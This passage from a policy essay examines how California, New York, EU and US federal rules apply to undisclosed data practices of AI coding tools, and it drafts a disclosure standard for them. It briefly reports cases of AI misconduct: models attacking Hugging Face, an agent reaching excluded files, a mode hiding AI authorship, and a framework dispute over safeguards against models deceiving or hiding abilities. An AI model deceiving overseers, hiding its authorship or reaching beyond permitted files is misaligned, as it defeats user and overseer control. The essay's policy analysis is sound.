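If the base model took a quarter of the total computation, as Cursor said, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Even if the model had exceeded the threshold, Cursor wouldn't have had to name Kimi, because the report has no entry for a base model. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that it might later need another law for smaller companies' models, but again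 because of catastrophic risk.

### Misleading statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their safety frameworks. The ban applies wherever the company makes the statement, so it could cover a launch post. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 discussed safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, which are plausibly part of managing catastrophic risk. But Anthropic's promises about those safeguards were accurate, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban wouldn't apply to the label "Improve the model", however misleading it was, because the label has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

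The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes "enhanced whistleblower protections" for employees who report safety violations. They cover staff who assess or manage the most serious safety incidents, who can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the authorities without retaliation. An engineer who objected to Grok Build's uploads would have had to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected breach of any law. Neither law would clearly protect someone who revealed a practice that was secret but legal.

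California's SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents to the state, but it defines those incidents narrowly. Most categories require an injury, a death or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED reported that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Under SB 53, a break-in at another company isn't automatically reportable. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so users might not see them.

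Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law, SB 53, with ten principles of AI governance, including data stewardship. It finds that the law aligns with them only partially or vaguely, and calls it "foundational but limited". That seems fair, although the legislature never meant SB 53 to govern everything an AI company does with data.

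### An alleged breach over a coding model

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have safeguards meant to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

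OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, according to Fortune.

OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model.

The good-faith exemption in SB 53 covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would therefore help it more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. The clarification is also weaker evidence than the framework, because OpenAI published it with the model in dispute.

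Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework mainly faced embarrassment. Under the law, it can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But companies write their own frameworks, so those that make precise promises take on more legal risk than those that make vague ones. They can also weaken a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

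### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it required no disclosures in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

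New York's amended RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk lists the main duties as filing disclosures with the state, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

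The second state's law adds little for users of coding tools, because a company can probably reuse most of the documents it wrote for California, which are about catastrophic risk.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Developers must prepare three main kinds of information:

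| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation on how the company built and tested the model | Regulators, on request |
| The model's abilities, limits and technical requirements | Companies that build products on it |
| A summary of the training data | The public |

A programmer who uses a finished coding agent therefore sees only the last of these, unless the company publishes more. But the Commission's template for the public summary has a field for "model dependencies", where a company that has modified an existing general-purpose model names the original. Cursor would have had to write "Kimi K2.5" there if the duty applied to it.

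Cursor probably became a provider in its own right when it built Composer 2. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Cursor said that a quarter of Composer 2's computation came from the base, so Cursor used three times as much as went into the original (0.75 ÷ 0.25). Cursor could argue that a model specialised for coding isn't general-purpose, and the Commission couldn't yet issue fines when Composer 2 came out in March. Still, of the year's discoveries, this one most closely matches an existing disclosure duty.

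The template also requires a company to state whether it trained the model on users' interactions with the model or on user data from its other products. If xAI or Z.ai had trained a model on the uploaded repositories and offered that model in Europe, the summary should have disclosed this in general terms. Neither company would have had to mention uploads that it stored but never used for training.

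A similar California law already requires developers to publish documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems available to Californians, according to CalMatters' digest of SB 53. The requirement has no 10²⁶ threshold and extends to companies that substantially modify a system, so it applies to many developers that SB 53 does not cover. Like the European summary, it covers training but not collection.

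Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce serious risks to society. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of the code. The AI Act still binds both companies, but they have to show compliance in some other way for the parts they did not sign.

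### Marking what AI produces

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise it. The dates changed in July 2026, when the EU published an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, or Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the changes). It took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new timetable:

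- Systems released on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from that day.
- Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026.

Both dates have passed. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark, a signal in Claude's output that lets software identify where the content came from. The company's page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains the approach. Unlike Claude Code's marker, a watermark can still work after the company announces it, as long as it is hard to remove.

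Article 50 would only partly have addressed undercover mode, which removed signs of AI authorship from contributions by Anthropic's staff. The mode became public in March, before the marking duty began. That duty, now in force, requires only a mark that software can detect, and a project's maintainers might never run the software. Readers must be told that text is AI-written only if it informs the public on matters of public interest, which a bug fix would rarely do. Article 50 also requires systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI. It is debatable whether an agent interacts directly with people when it writes the description of a proposed code change, especially if an employee submits it.

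### Personal data in a code repository

Privacy law covers more of what coding tools do because it applies to products of every kind. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data must tell people why it is collecting the data, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. The company may collect only what it needs for the stated purpose, including under its default settings, and may not later use the data for a purpose incompatible with that one.

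These rules can apply to uploaded source code even when the code itself contains no information about people, because Git records the name and email address of whoever made each change. The bundle that cereblab recovered from Grok Build contained a project's whole history, and most of ZCode's package came from Git's folder, so those uploads would normally contain personal data, sometimes about colleagues who had never installed the tool. The GDPR has a separate notice rule for data that a company obtains from someone other than the person concerned.

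If xAI offered Grok Build to individuals in Europe without a notice that covered the uploads, it would have had difficulty complying. But when an employer buys the tool, the employer usually decides how the data may be used, and the tool's maker has to follow the employer's written instructions. The maker has to be open with the employer, but the programmer using the tool may learn nothing.

Anthropic's marker is harder to assess. A time zone and a server address become personal data once they are attached to someone's account. But the GDPR's notice rules focus on why data is used, so a general statement that Anthropic uses account data to detect resale and abuse might have been enough, without any mention of an altered apostrophe.

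China's Personal Information Protection Law requires more detail in one respect, since a company must tell people how it handles their information and what types it collects, as well as why. The company must also collect only the minimum the purpose requires, which is hard to reconcile with ZCode's hundreds of megabytes. Like the GDPR, the law protects people's information rather than trade secrets, so it doesn't protect a client's confidential algorithm unless personal information is included with it.

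### Reading from the user's device

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, covers any information stored on a user's device. Before a company reads that information, it must clearly inform the user and get consent, unless the reading is "strictly necessary" for a service the user has requested. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed, in a case about the online lottery company Planet49, that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal.

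A coding agent has to read the files relevant to its task, so those should fall within the exception. Grok Build's uploads would not, because the tool uploaded a project even when cereblab had told the agent not to open anything.

The marker might also have needed consent. Claude Code had to read the server address to know where to send requests, and could reasonably use the time zone to get the date right, but checking both for links to China was an additional purpose. European privacy regulators wrote in 2012 that a cookie with several purposes is exempt from the consent rule only if every purpose qualifies for an exemption, and the same reasoning would apply to the marker. However, most of the people it flagged were probably in China, where the directive would rarely help them.

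### Where the gaps are

In the United States, frontier safety laws generally cover models and catastrophic risk, privacy laws cover personal data, and neither covers proprietary code or unannounced changes to a model. This description is not fully accurate for Europe. The table assumes that each tool was available where the law applies and that the company complied.

| Practice | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Privacy and device rules |
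|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Disclosure in a report, but no notice to affected users | Possibly disclosure to business customers | No disclosure |
| Claude Code's marker | No disclosure | No disclosure | Purpose, and perhaps consent in Europe |
| Grok Build's and ZCode's uploads | No disclosure | Only if the company trained on the data | Notice of personal data; consent in Europe for unnecessary reading |
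| Composer 2's base model | No disclosure | Probably named in the training summary | No disclosure |
| Claude Code's lower default effort | No disclosure | No disclosure | No disclosure |

The last row needs a qualification because European consumer law covers some changes to digital services. The 2019 Digital Content Directive requires a company to tell consumers clearly when it changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must usually warn them in advance and let them cancel. A hobbyist who paid for Claude Code could try to rely on these rules, but a professional programmer couldn't, because the directive defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession.

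Businesses can ask for similar terms in a contract, and a large customer may get them, but a freelancer who clicks "agree" won't. The largest remaining gap therefore affects professional users who lack the bargaining power to negotiate, particularly in the US, where no general federal law requires consent before a program reads a file.

Even the European rules that apply don't guarantee that users find out about undisclosed practices. Most depend on the company describing its own product accurately, and a regulator can't act until it discovers a problem. Outsiders found the practices of 2026 by inspecting products, when laws that probably prohibited some of those practices were already in force.

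### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. SpaceX owns xAI and Cursor, so the accord includes the makers of every tool in the table except ZCode.

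The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the Reuters report on the deadline.

An auditor with access to a company's servers could check things that outside testers can't, such as whether xAI really deleted the repositories. But the auditors' stated job is to monitor model safety, and customers learn nothing from an audit that goes only to a company's board. The accord would help users of coding tools much more if the January standards covered the tools' data collection and required the companies to publish the findings.

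### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

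The FRONTIER Act has the clearest public component. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the requirements of the version introduced in July. That version used the same 10²⁶ threshold as California, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also have exempted companies' assessment reports to the regulator from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which now sets no binding federal safety standards.

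Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would check the model first. Customers would know that a model had passed, which is useful, but they would learn little about the program that connects it to their files.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and "increased transparency from frontier labs" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators might well have noticed a safeguard like Fable 5's, since it changed how the model performed, but they would have had less reason to examine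 Grok Build's upload code.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could matter if an agent damaged someone else's system, but it doesn't fit the uploads well, because the client program sent the data and the model had no part in the decision. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

A separate Senate measure may be more relevant to ordinary users. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, that it would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The FTC already judges what companies tell customers about their products, so it would be better suited to overseeing a coding tool's data practices than a regulator set up to prevent catastrophes. The measure's value to programmers would depend on whether the required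 disclosures covered the installed tool as well as the model.

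## Writing a disclosure standard for developer tools

Existing laws give professional programmers few ways to find out what a coding tool sends to its maker, especially in the United States. A disclosure standard, which is a list of requirements that a maker agrees to meet and outsiders can check, could help. For example, if a maker agrees to publish every server its tool contacts, one recording of the tool contacting an unlisted server would prove a breach.

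The standard drafted here has eight items. Makers could adopt all of them without waiting for legislation.

### What users report

The Reddit study by Akhond and colleagues is useful evidence of what a standard should cover. They collected 1.1 million posts from between January 2023 and March 2026 and used a language model to pick out 3,801 that might concern security or privacy in AI coding tools. Two of the researchers read them all and kept 446.

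The researchers also checked 300 of the posts that the model had rejected and found no relevant ones, but that sample is too small to show that the model missed few. If 1% of the 1.1 million rejected posts were relevant, the model would have missed 11,000, and a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The percentages therefore describe only the complaints that the researchers found, which may be a small part of the total.

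| Complaint | Share of the 194 privacy posts |
|---|---|
| Users couldn't tell what the tool collected, kept or sent | 45.9% |
| The tool read passwords, personal data or private files | 23.7% |
| The tool or its maker kept or exposed data | 15.5% |
| The tool sent or collected data without approval | 11.9% |
| The tool mixed up data from different users or projects | 8.8% |

Some posts fall into more than one row. More than half of the posts in the first row expressed a general worry about privacy, and the others mostly complained about vague policies or settings that collected data by default.

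Of the 1,318 comments that offered practical advice on such problems, 345 recommended stricter settings, 105 recommended running the tool in an isolated environment, and 94 recommended a model on the user's own machine. Only 38 suggested turning off telemetry, but many of the comments were about security problems such as deleted files, so the low number doesn't show that users are unconcerned about telemetry.

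Akhond and colleagues recommend that makers explain the main privacy trade-offs during installation and give users easy access to logs of what the tool did. The first two items would put much of this into practice.

### An outgoing-data declaration

> The maker must publish a list of every server the client contacts. For each server, the list must give the kinds of data the client sends, what triggers the sending, the maximum amount sent and how to turn the sending off. The client must not send anything the list leaves out.

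林 and 郑 proposed that developers declare which servers a tool sends data to and what kinds of data it sends. Independent software could then compare the declaration with the tool's traffic. The declaration would be more useful if it also stated what triggers each upload and how much data is sent. Without those details, xAI could have truthfully listed a storage server that received "project files", and users might not have realised that Grok Build uploaded whole projects unprompted. With them, xAI and Z.ai would have had to describe their uploads or break the standard.

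The declaration should be easy to write, because a maker's engineers already need to know which servers the client uses. Keeping it accurate is more work. The maker could add an automatic test that records the client's traffic and blocks a release if the traffic doesn't match the declaration.

The declaration should cover only the client's own traffic. A coding agent also runs commands, and a command that installs a library can contact almost any address, so the maker can't list every server. The log described below can record the connections that commands make.

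Here is a declaration for Larkspur, an imaginary coding agent.

**Larkspur 4.2: outgoing-data declaration, 1 December 2026**

| Server | Data sent | Trigger | Limit | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| api.larkspur.example | Messages, system prompt, files the agent opens, output of its commands | Each request to the model | 4 MB per request | None, because Larkspur can't answer without it |
| stats.larkspur.example | Version, features used, error counts; no prompts, code or file names | Every 10 minutes while open | 1 MB a day | "Send usage statistics" (on by default) |
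| crashes.othercompany.example | Error message and the part of Larkspur that failed | A crash | 5 MB a day | "Send crash reports" (off by default) |
| flags.larkspur.example | Version and account number | Start-up, then hourly | 100 KB a day | "Accept remote settings" (on by default) |
| updates.larkspur.example | Version and operating system | Once a day | 10 KB a day | "Update automatically" (on by default) |
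| wiki.larkspur.example | Current project files, without Git history or blocked files | The user runs "publish wiki" and confirms | 50 MB per command | "Allow wiki uploads" (off by default) |

| Data | Stored for | Used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the model | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged for abuse | Only if "Train on my sessions" is on (off by default) |
| Statistics and crash reports | 90 days | No |
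| Account number and version | 30 days | No |
| Wiki files | Up to 1 hour | No |

- *Model:* Larkspur Code 2, which the company trained from Cedar 70B, another company's open model.
- *Abuse detection:* Requests to the model carry signals based on the server address and time zone. The company uses them to detect resale and distillation. They can lead to a suspended account but never change an answer.
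- *Commands:* Programs that the agent runs may contact other servers. The log on the user's machine lists these connections.

A tester could turn each row into a check. If the tester opens a large project and tells Larkspur to reply "OK" without reading anything, the wiki server should receive nothing, and the servers for statistics, flags and updates may receive a few kilobytes.

Most of Larkspur's limits apply to a day or a command, because a limit on each request could let a whole project through in smaller pieces. Grok Build, for example, split its upload into chunks of about 75 MB. Daily or per-command limits wouldn't work well for the model server, because the client resends the conversation with every request. A session with 300 requests of 4 MB would legitimately send 1.2 GB. The rule that Larkspur sends only files the agent has opened is more useful there, and a tester can check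 it by planting canaries in unopened files.

### An outgoing-data log

> The client must keep a readable log on the user's machine of everything it sends. Each entry must give the time, server, size, kind of data and names of any files. The client must write the entry before it encrypts the data, and the user must be able to export the log.

林 and 郑 also proposed a log, because users couldn't see inside the package that ZCode encrypted on their machines. Claude Code's conversation record doesn't meet this requirement, because telemetry and other background traffic are separate from the conversation.

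The log wouldn't take up much space. If each of the 42,411 file names on ZCode's list took 100 bytes, the entry for the 313 MB package would have been about 4 MB.

A more serious drawback is that the log itself could reveal confidential information, such as a customer's name in a folder title. Akhond and colleagues quote a user who complained that Claude Code stored every message in a plain text file. The log should therefore contain file names and sizes but not the contents, and the client should delete old entries after a period the user can choose. A dishonest maker could leave entries out, so testers would still need to compare the log with recorded traffic.

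### Settings that do what their labels say

> Each data setting must have a label that makes clear whether the setting controls sending, storage or training. If the user turns off sending, the client must not send the data, whatever instructions it receives from the server. If the user blocks a file, the client must prevent the agent from reading it.

Under this rule, xAI would have had to replace "Improve the model" with something like "Train on my code" and provide a separate switch for uploads. Z.ai would have had to change its two switches in similar ways.

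Clear labels would also help with reports that are hard to interpret. One of the Reddit users in the study inspected Visual Studio Code's traffic and complained that the editor was sending project files with telemetry turned off. If an AI feature needed those files, the editor may have applied the telemetry setting correctly, but the user had no easy way to know. (The complaint is also hard to trace, because Akhond and colleagues give the same post identifier for a quotation about Anthropic's terms.)

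Reliably blocking a file can be much harder than rewording a label. A Cursor user in the study reported that the agent reached files on the exclusion list through the file system. An agent that can run commands has many ways to read a file, so the maker may need a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit what the agent can reach. Sandboxes can interfere with legitimate work, so some makers will reasonably not want to force them on everyone. Those makers could meet the standard by changing the label to "Ask the agent to avoid these files", so that users know not to keep real passwords in them.

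### The model behind each answer

> Every response must include the exact name and version of the model that wrote it, and the reasoning effort used. The version must change whenever the maker changes the model's weights, including by compressing them. The product page must name any existing model the maker trained its own from.

Under this standard, Cursor would have had to name Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2. In March, Claude Code users would have seen the lower reasoning effort on every answer, even if they had missed or forgotten the dialog about it.

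A tool can still choose a model automatically. In *Unmasking GitHub Copilot Agent*, Oleg summarises a discussion about Copilot's "Auto" mode, which may switch models according to the difficulty of the request. Users asked to see which model had produced each response. A label on the finished response would show them this and keep the convenience of "Auto".

The label adds only a few bytes to a response, but it could hurt a company's business by revealing to competitors whose model it uses, or by breaking a promise of secrecy to its supplier. However, a developer identified Composer 2's base model within hours, so this kind of secret may not last long. Customers with rules about where their software comes from also need the information.

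### Notice of a weakened answer

> If a safeguard blocks, redirects or weakens an answer, the maker must tell the user in the same response, in a form that software can also read. The notice must give the general subject and a way to appeal.

This rule would have ruled out the first version of Fable 5's safeguard but not its replacement. It applies to interventions in particular requests. It doesn't apply to caution that the maker trained into the model for everyone, because nobody could say how each answer would have read without that training.

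The main drawback of requiring a notice is that it leads to more false alarms and gives attackers more feedback, a problem Anthropic faced with Fable 5. The standard should still require a notice every time, so that users can report mistakes. A maker that fears catastrophic misuse can refuse a request openly without explaining which words triggered the refusal.

Delaying notice by a day might be a reasonable compromise for the most dangerous subjects. An attacker who tests thousands of variations would get feedback late, and an innocent user would still find out. But that user might rely on the answer in the meantime, so an auditor should have to approve any delay.

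### A changelog that includes remote changes

> The maker must publish a dated entry before it changes what the tool sends, which model answers, a default setting, or what the agent may do without asking. This includes changes made through remote flags and experiments. For an urgent fix, the maker may publish the entry up to 24 hours after the change. It must keep old entries and mark any corrections.

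Anthropic would have had to announce Claude Code's marker in April and its removal at the end of June. Z.ai couldn't have deleted the line about snapshot uploads. xAI would have had to report within a day that it had turned off Grok Build's uploads remotely, which would have helped anyone trying to work out when the uploads stopped.

A tool can have hundreds of remote flags, and listing them all would make the important changes hard to find. The four categories should exclude most flags, such as one that moves a button.

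Experiments are harder to disclose because people may behave differently if they know about one. The maker could publish an experiment's subject and dates but wait until it ends to tell users which group they were in. Before running an experiment that collects new data, the maker would also have to add that data to the declaration and give users a way to turn the collection off.

### Storage and training as separate facts

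> For each kind of data, including data derived from it, the maker must separately state how long it stores the data, who can read the data, and whether it uses the data to train models. The maker must list every exception and the longest storage period under each one.

Some companies, such as xAI, answer questions about storage with reassurances about training. Customers can also assume that stored data will be used for training, which can hurt a company that doesn't train on it. When Anthropic began keeping business customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days, some customers worried that it would learn from their intellectual property. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company needed the data to detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts, and says that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

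The rule should include derived data because a promise about prompts and code may not cover it. A small example is Claude Code's record of whether a user had sworn. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on customer data by default, but both collect anonymised metadata to improve their products.

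This item takes little work because a company's lawyers and engineers should already know the answers. If a company can keep flagged prompts for two years, stating only "30 days" is misleading. Companies may prefer to give one storage period because a list of exceptions is harder to read, but Larkspur's table fits both periods in one cell.

### Labels for AI-written code

> By default, the tool must add a line naming itself to each commit or proposed change the agent writes. Users may turn this off, but the maker's employees must leave it on when they contribute to other people's projects.

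(A commit is a saved change in a project's history.) The last sentence would have prohibited Anthropic's undercover mode, though the label wouldn't have to name an unreleased model.

Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI software, asks contributors for more detail. In *AI Generated Code Isn’t Cheating* (2026), it describes the form people fill in when they propose a change to its any-llm project. They state whether they used no AI, used it for drafting or refactoring, or generated everything with it. They also name the model and tool.

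Mozilla.ai accepts all three kinds of contribution. It argues that reviewers can give better feedback if they know how someone produced the code. For fully generated code, a reviewer can suggest better prompts without worrying about insulting the contributor. The project can also learn which models work well with its code. On the form, Mozilla.ai also asks contributors to answer reviewers' questions themselves and not paste in a chatbot's reply.

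Sean McArthur, an open-source developer, argues against labelling AI-generated work in *AI disclosures provide no value* (2026). He says AI-written material is usually easy to recognise because it is too long and has "a certain smell", and when he can't tell, he doesn't care. He may merge the code if it is good, but the words "Generated with Claude" don't help him decide. He trusts people who have done good work before.

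McArthur is probably right that a label is a poor guide to quality, and a careless contributor can remove it or lie on a form. But his method works best for an experienced reviewer who knows the contributors, and it helps less with newcomers, who have no reputation yet. Other projects may have rules on AI-written code that they can't apply without some disclosure, and a reviewer who finds the label useless can ignore it.

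A tool's label also can't replace Mozilla.ai's form, because it can show that the tool wrote a change, but not whether the programmer understood it or rewrote half of it afterwards. Labeling is the least important of the eight items, because a missing label does much less harm than an unexpected upload.

### Keeping abuse detection partly secret

A maker can't publish every detail of how it catches resellers and attackers, so the standard should allow tiered disclosure, in which some people learn more than others.

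| Who learns it | What they learn |
|---|---|
| Everyone | That the check exists, its purpose, the kinds of data it uses, what it can do to a user, and how to appeal |
| An auditor bound to secrecy | The exact signals, lists and thresholds, the error rate, and when the maker will review or end the check |
| Everyone, after the check ends | How it worked |

The public statement for Claude Code's marker could have been: "If you use a custom server address, requests carry a signal based on that address and your time zone. Anthropic uses it to detect resale and distillation." The auditor would have received the lists of domains and keywords. A good auditor might have questioned the entry that matched every ".cn" address. With a review date, Anthropic might have removed the marker sooner.

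The public statement would have helped some resellers, who could have changed their computers' time zone. That drawback seems acceptable because a vaguer statement, such as "We use signals to protect our services", would leave users knowing almost nothing about what the tool reads. The maker would still have to disclose any weakened answer.

Anthropic already explains its 30-day storage rule at two levels of detail. On a privacy page, it explains whom the rule affects and refers readers to a technical white paper for the threats the rule is meant to address. This makes the page easier to read, but it doesn't replace showing the confidential details to an auditor.

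### What existing standards supply

Several existing standards could provide parts of this one.

| Building block | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | A list of the components in a program | What the program sends |
| Bill of materials for AI | Data flows, data use and the base model | Triggers, amounts and off switches |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Names for the requested and responding models | Fields for base models and weakened answers |
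| NIST's agent initiative | A place to develop agent standards | A stated focus on makers' own data collection |
| Agent security rules and certification | Checks against outside attackers | Checks on the maker |

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations updated its recommended contents in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new version includes a digital signature from whoever wrote the list and a hash of each component. CISA also expects authors to mark unknown information explicitly. A disclosure standard should copy this, because otherwise a reader can't tell "none" from "not checked". But a bill of materials for Grok Build could have named the code library that handled uploads without revealing that the tool uploaded anything. CISA's document does not cover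 any extra elements needed for AI and cloud services.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) drew up such elements for AI, and they come closest to an outgoing-data declaration. They include the flow of data from source to destination, the outside services a system uses, and a link to documentation on how the system uses data. They also include any earlier model from which the developer trained the current one, so a full entry for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5.

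The G7 elements are voluntary. The linked documentation "may contain" information on whether the company uses data to improve its model, so a company could follow the guidance and leave this out. The working group expects to expand the list. Triggers, limits and off switches would be good additions.

OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered. For a commercial model, both fields must contain the exact name. A company that logs both can spot a visible fallback by checking whether the names differ.

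The second field is only recommended, though, and the conventions are still marked as in development. They have no field for a base model or a weakened answer. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have left the two names identical. The log is also accurate only if the server reports the right model.

The US standards agency, NIST, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reads the initiative as focusing on interoperability, identity management and security controls. None of this work specifically addresses what a tool's maker collects. But NIST says the initiative should build public trust in agents, so a disclosure standard would fit its aims.

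林 and 郑 see the same gap in newer security rules and certification schemes for coding agents. Most of these rules assume that the maker is on the user's side and the threat comes from outside. For example, a certifier might check whether an attacker can trick the agent into leaking a file. But Grok Build and ZCode uploaded files through a part of the client that the model didn't control, so permission checks on the agent wouldn't have stopped the uploads. 林 and 郑 conclude that none of the existing frameworks would have flagged them. They don't check the frameworks clause by clause, so this may be too sweeping, but their explanation of the gap is convincing.

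### Adoption through buyers' contracts

Large customers can demand disclosure without waiting for a standards body, but the dispute over Fable 5's data storage shows that their influence is limited. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode the company's existing agreements not to store customer data. Customers with these agreements had to accept storage or do without the new models.

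In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms were demanding guarantees or cutting back. Reuters gives the details:

- Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work.
- Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable promise to store no data before it would offer the models through its software.
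- Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

The report relied on unnamed sources, and none of the companies immediately responded to Reuters. If the report is accurate, the most useful word for anyone drafting a contract is Palantir's "irrevocable", because a promise to store nothing protects the customer much less if the supplier can withdraw it when the next model comes out.

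By then Anthropic was already backing away from its data retention rule. Willing (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* on 2 September, less than three months after the rule took effect. Under the new system, Anthropic still monitors requests over time, but customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Warnings of misuse go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data storage.

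"Drops" in the headline is a slight overstatement. A later Anthropic help page describes the new system as an option for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make storage by Anthropic difficult. The standard terms still apply to other business customers.

The customers could object because Anthropic had announced the rule. Nobody could have negotiated over Claude Code's marker or Grok Build's uploads before outsiders found them. A buyer should therefore ask for the declaration first and make it part of the contract:

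> The supplier will keep to the attached declaration for the whole term. It will give 30 days' notice before the tool sends a new kind of data, or before the supplier stores or trains on data in a new way. The customer may then cancel and receive a refund for the unused period. The supplier will publish the declaration and every change to it.

Suppliers will resist the notice period because they sometimes need to respond quickly to a new kind of attack. The contract could let them act at once and notify the customer within a day, as long as the customer can still cancel.

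The duty to publish matters most to people who aren't party to the contract. Anthropic designed its new storage system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Individual subscribers got nothing comparable. According to an Anthropic help page, the 30-day rule didn't affect them because the company already stored their data, including data from Claude Code. A freelancer can't negotiate with Anthropic, but could read a declaration that a bank had required the company to publish.

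## Checking that a disclosure is true and stays true

A maker's outgoing-data declaration can be detailed and still be wrong, by mistake or on purpose. App stores have tried a similar scheme. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to publish a privacy label that lists the kinds of data their app collects. Developers fill in the label themselves, and at launch Apple told users that it hadn't verified the information.

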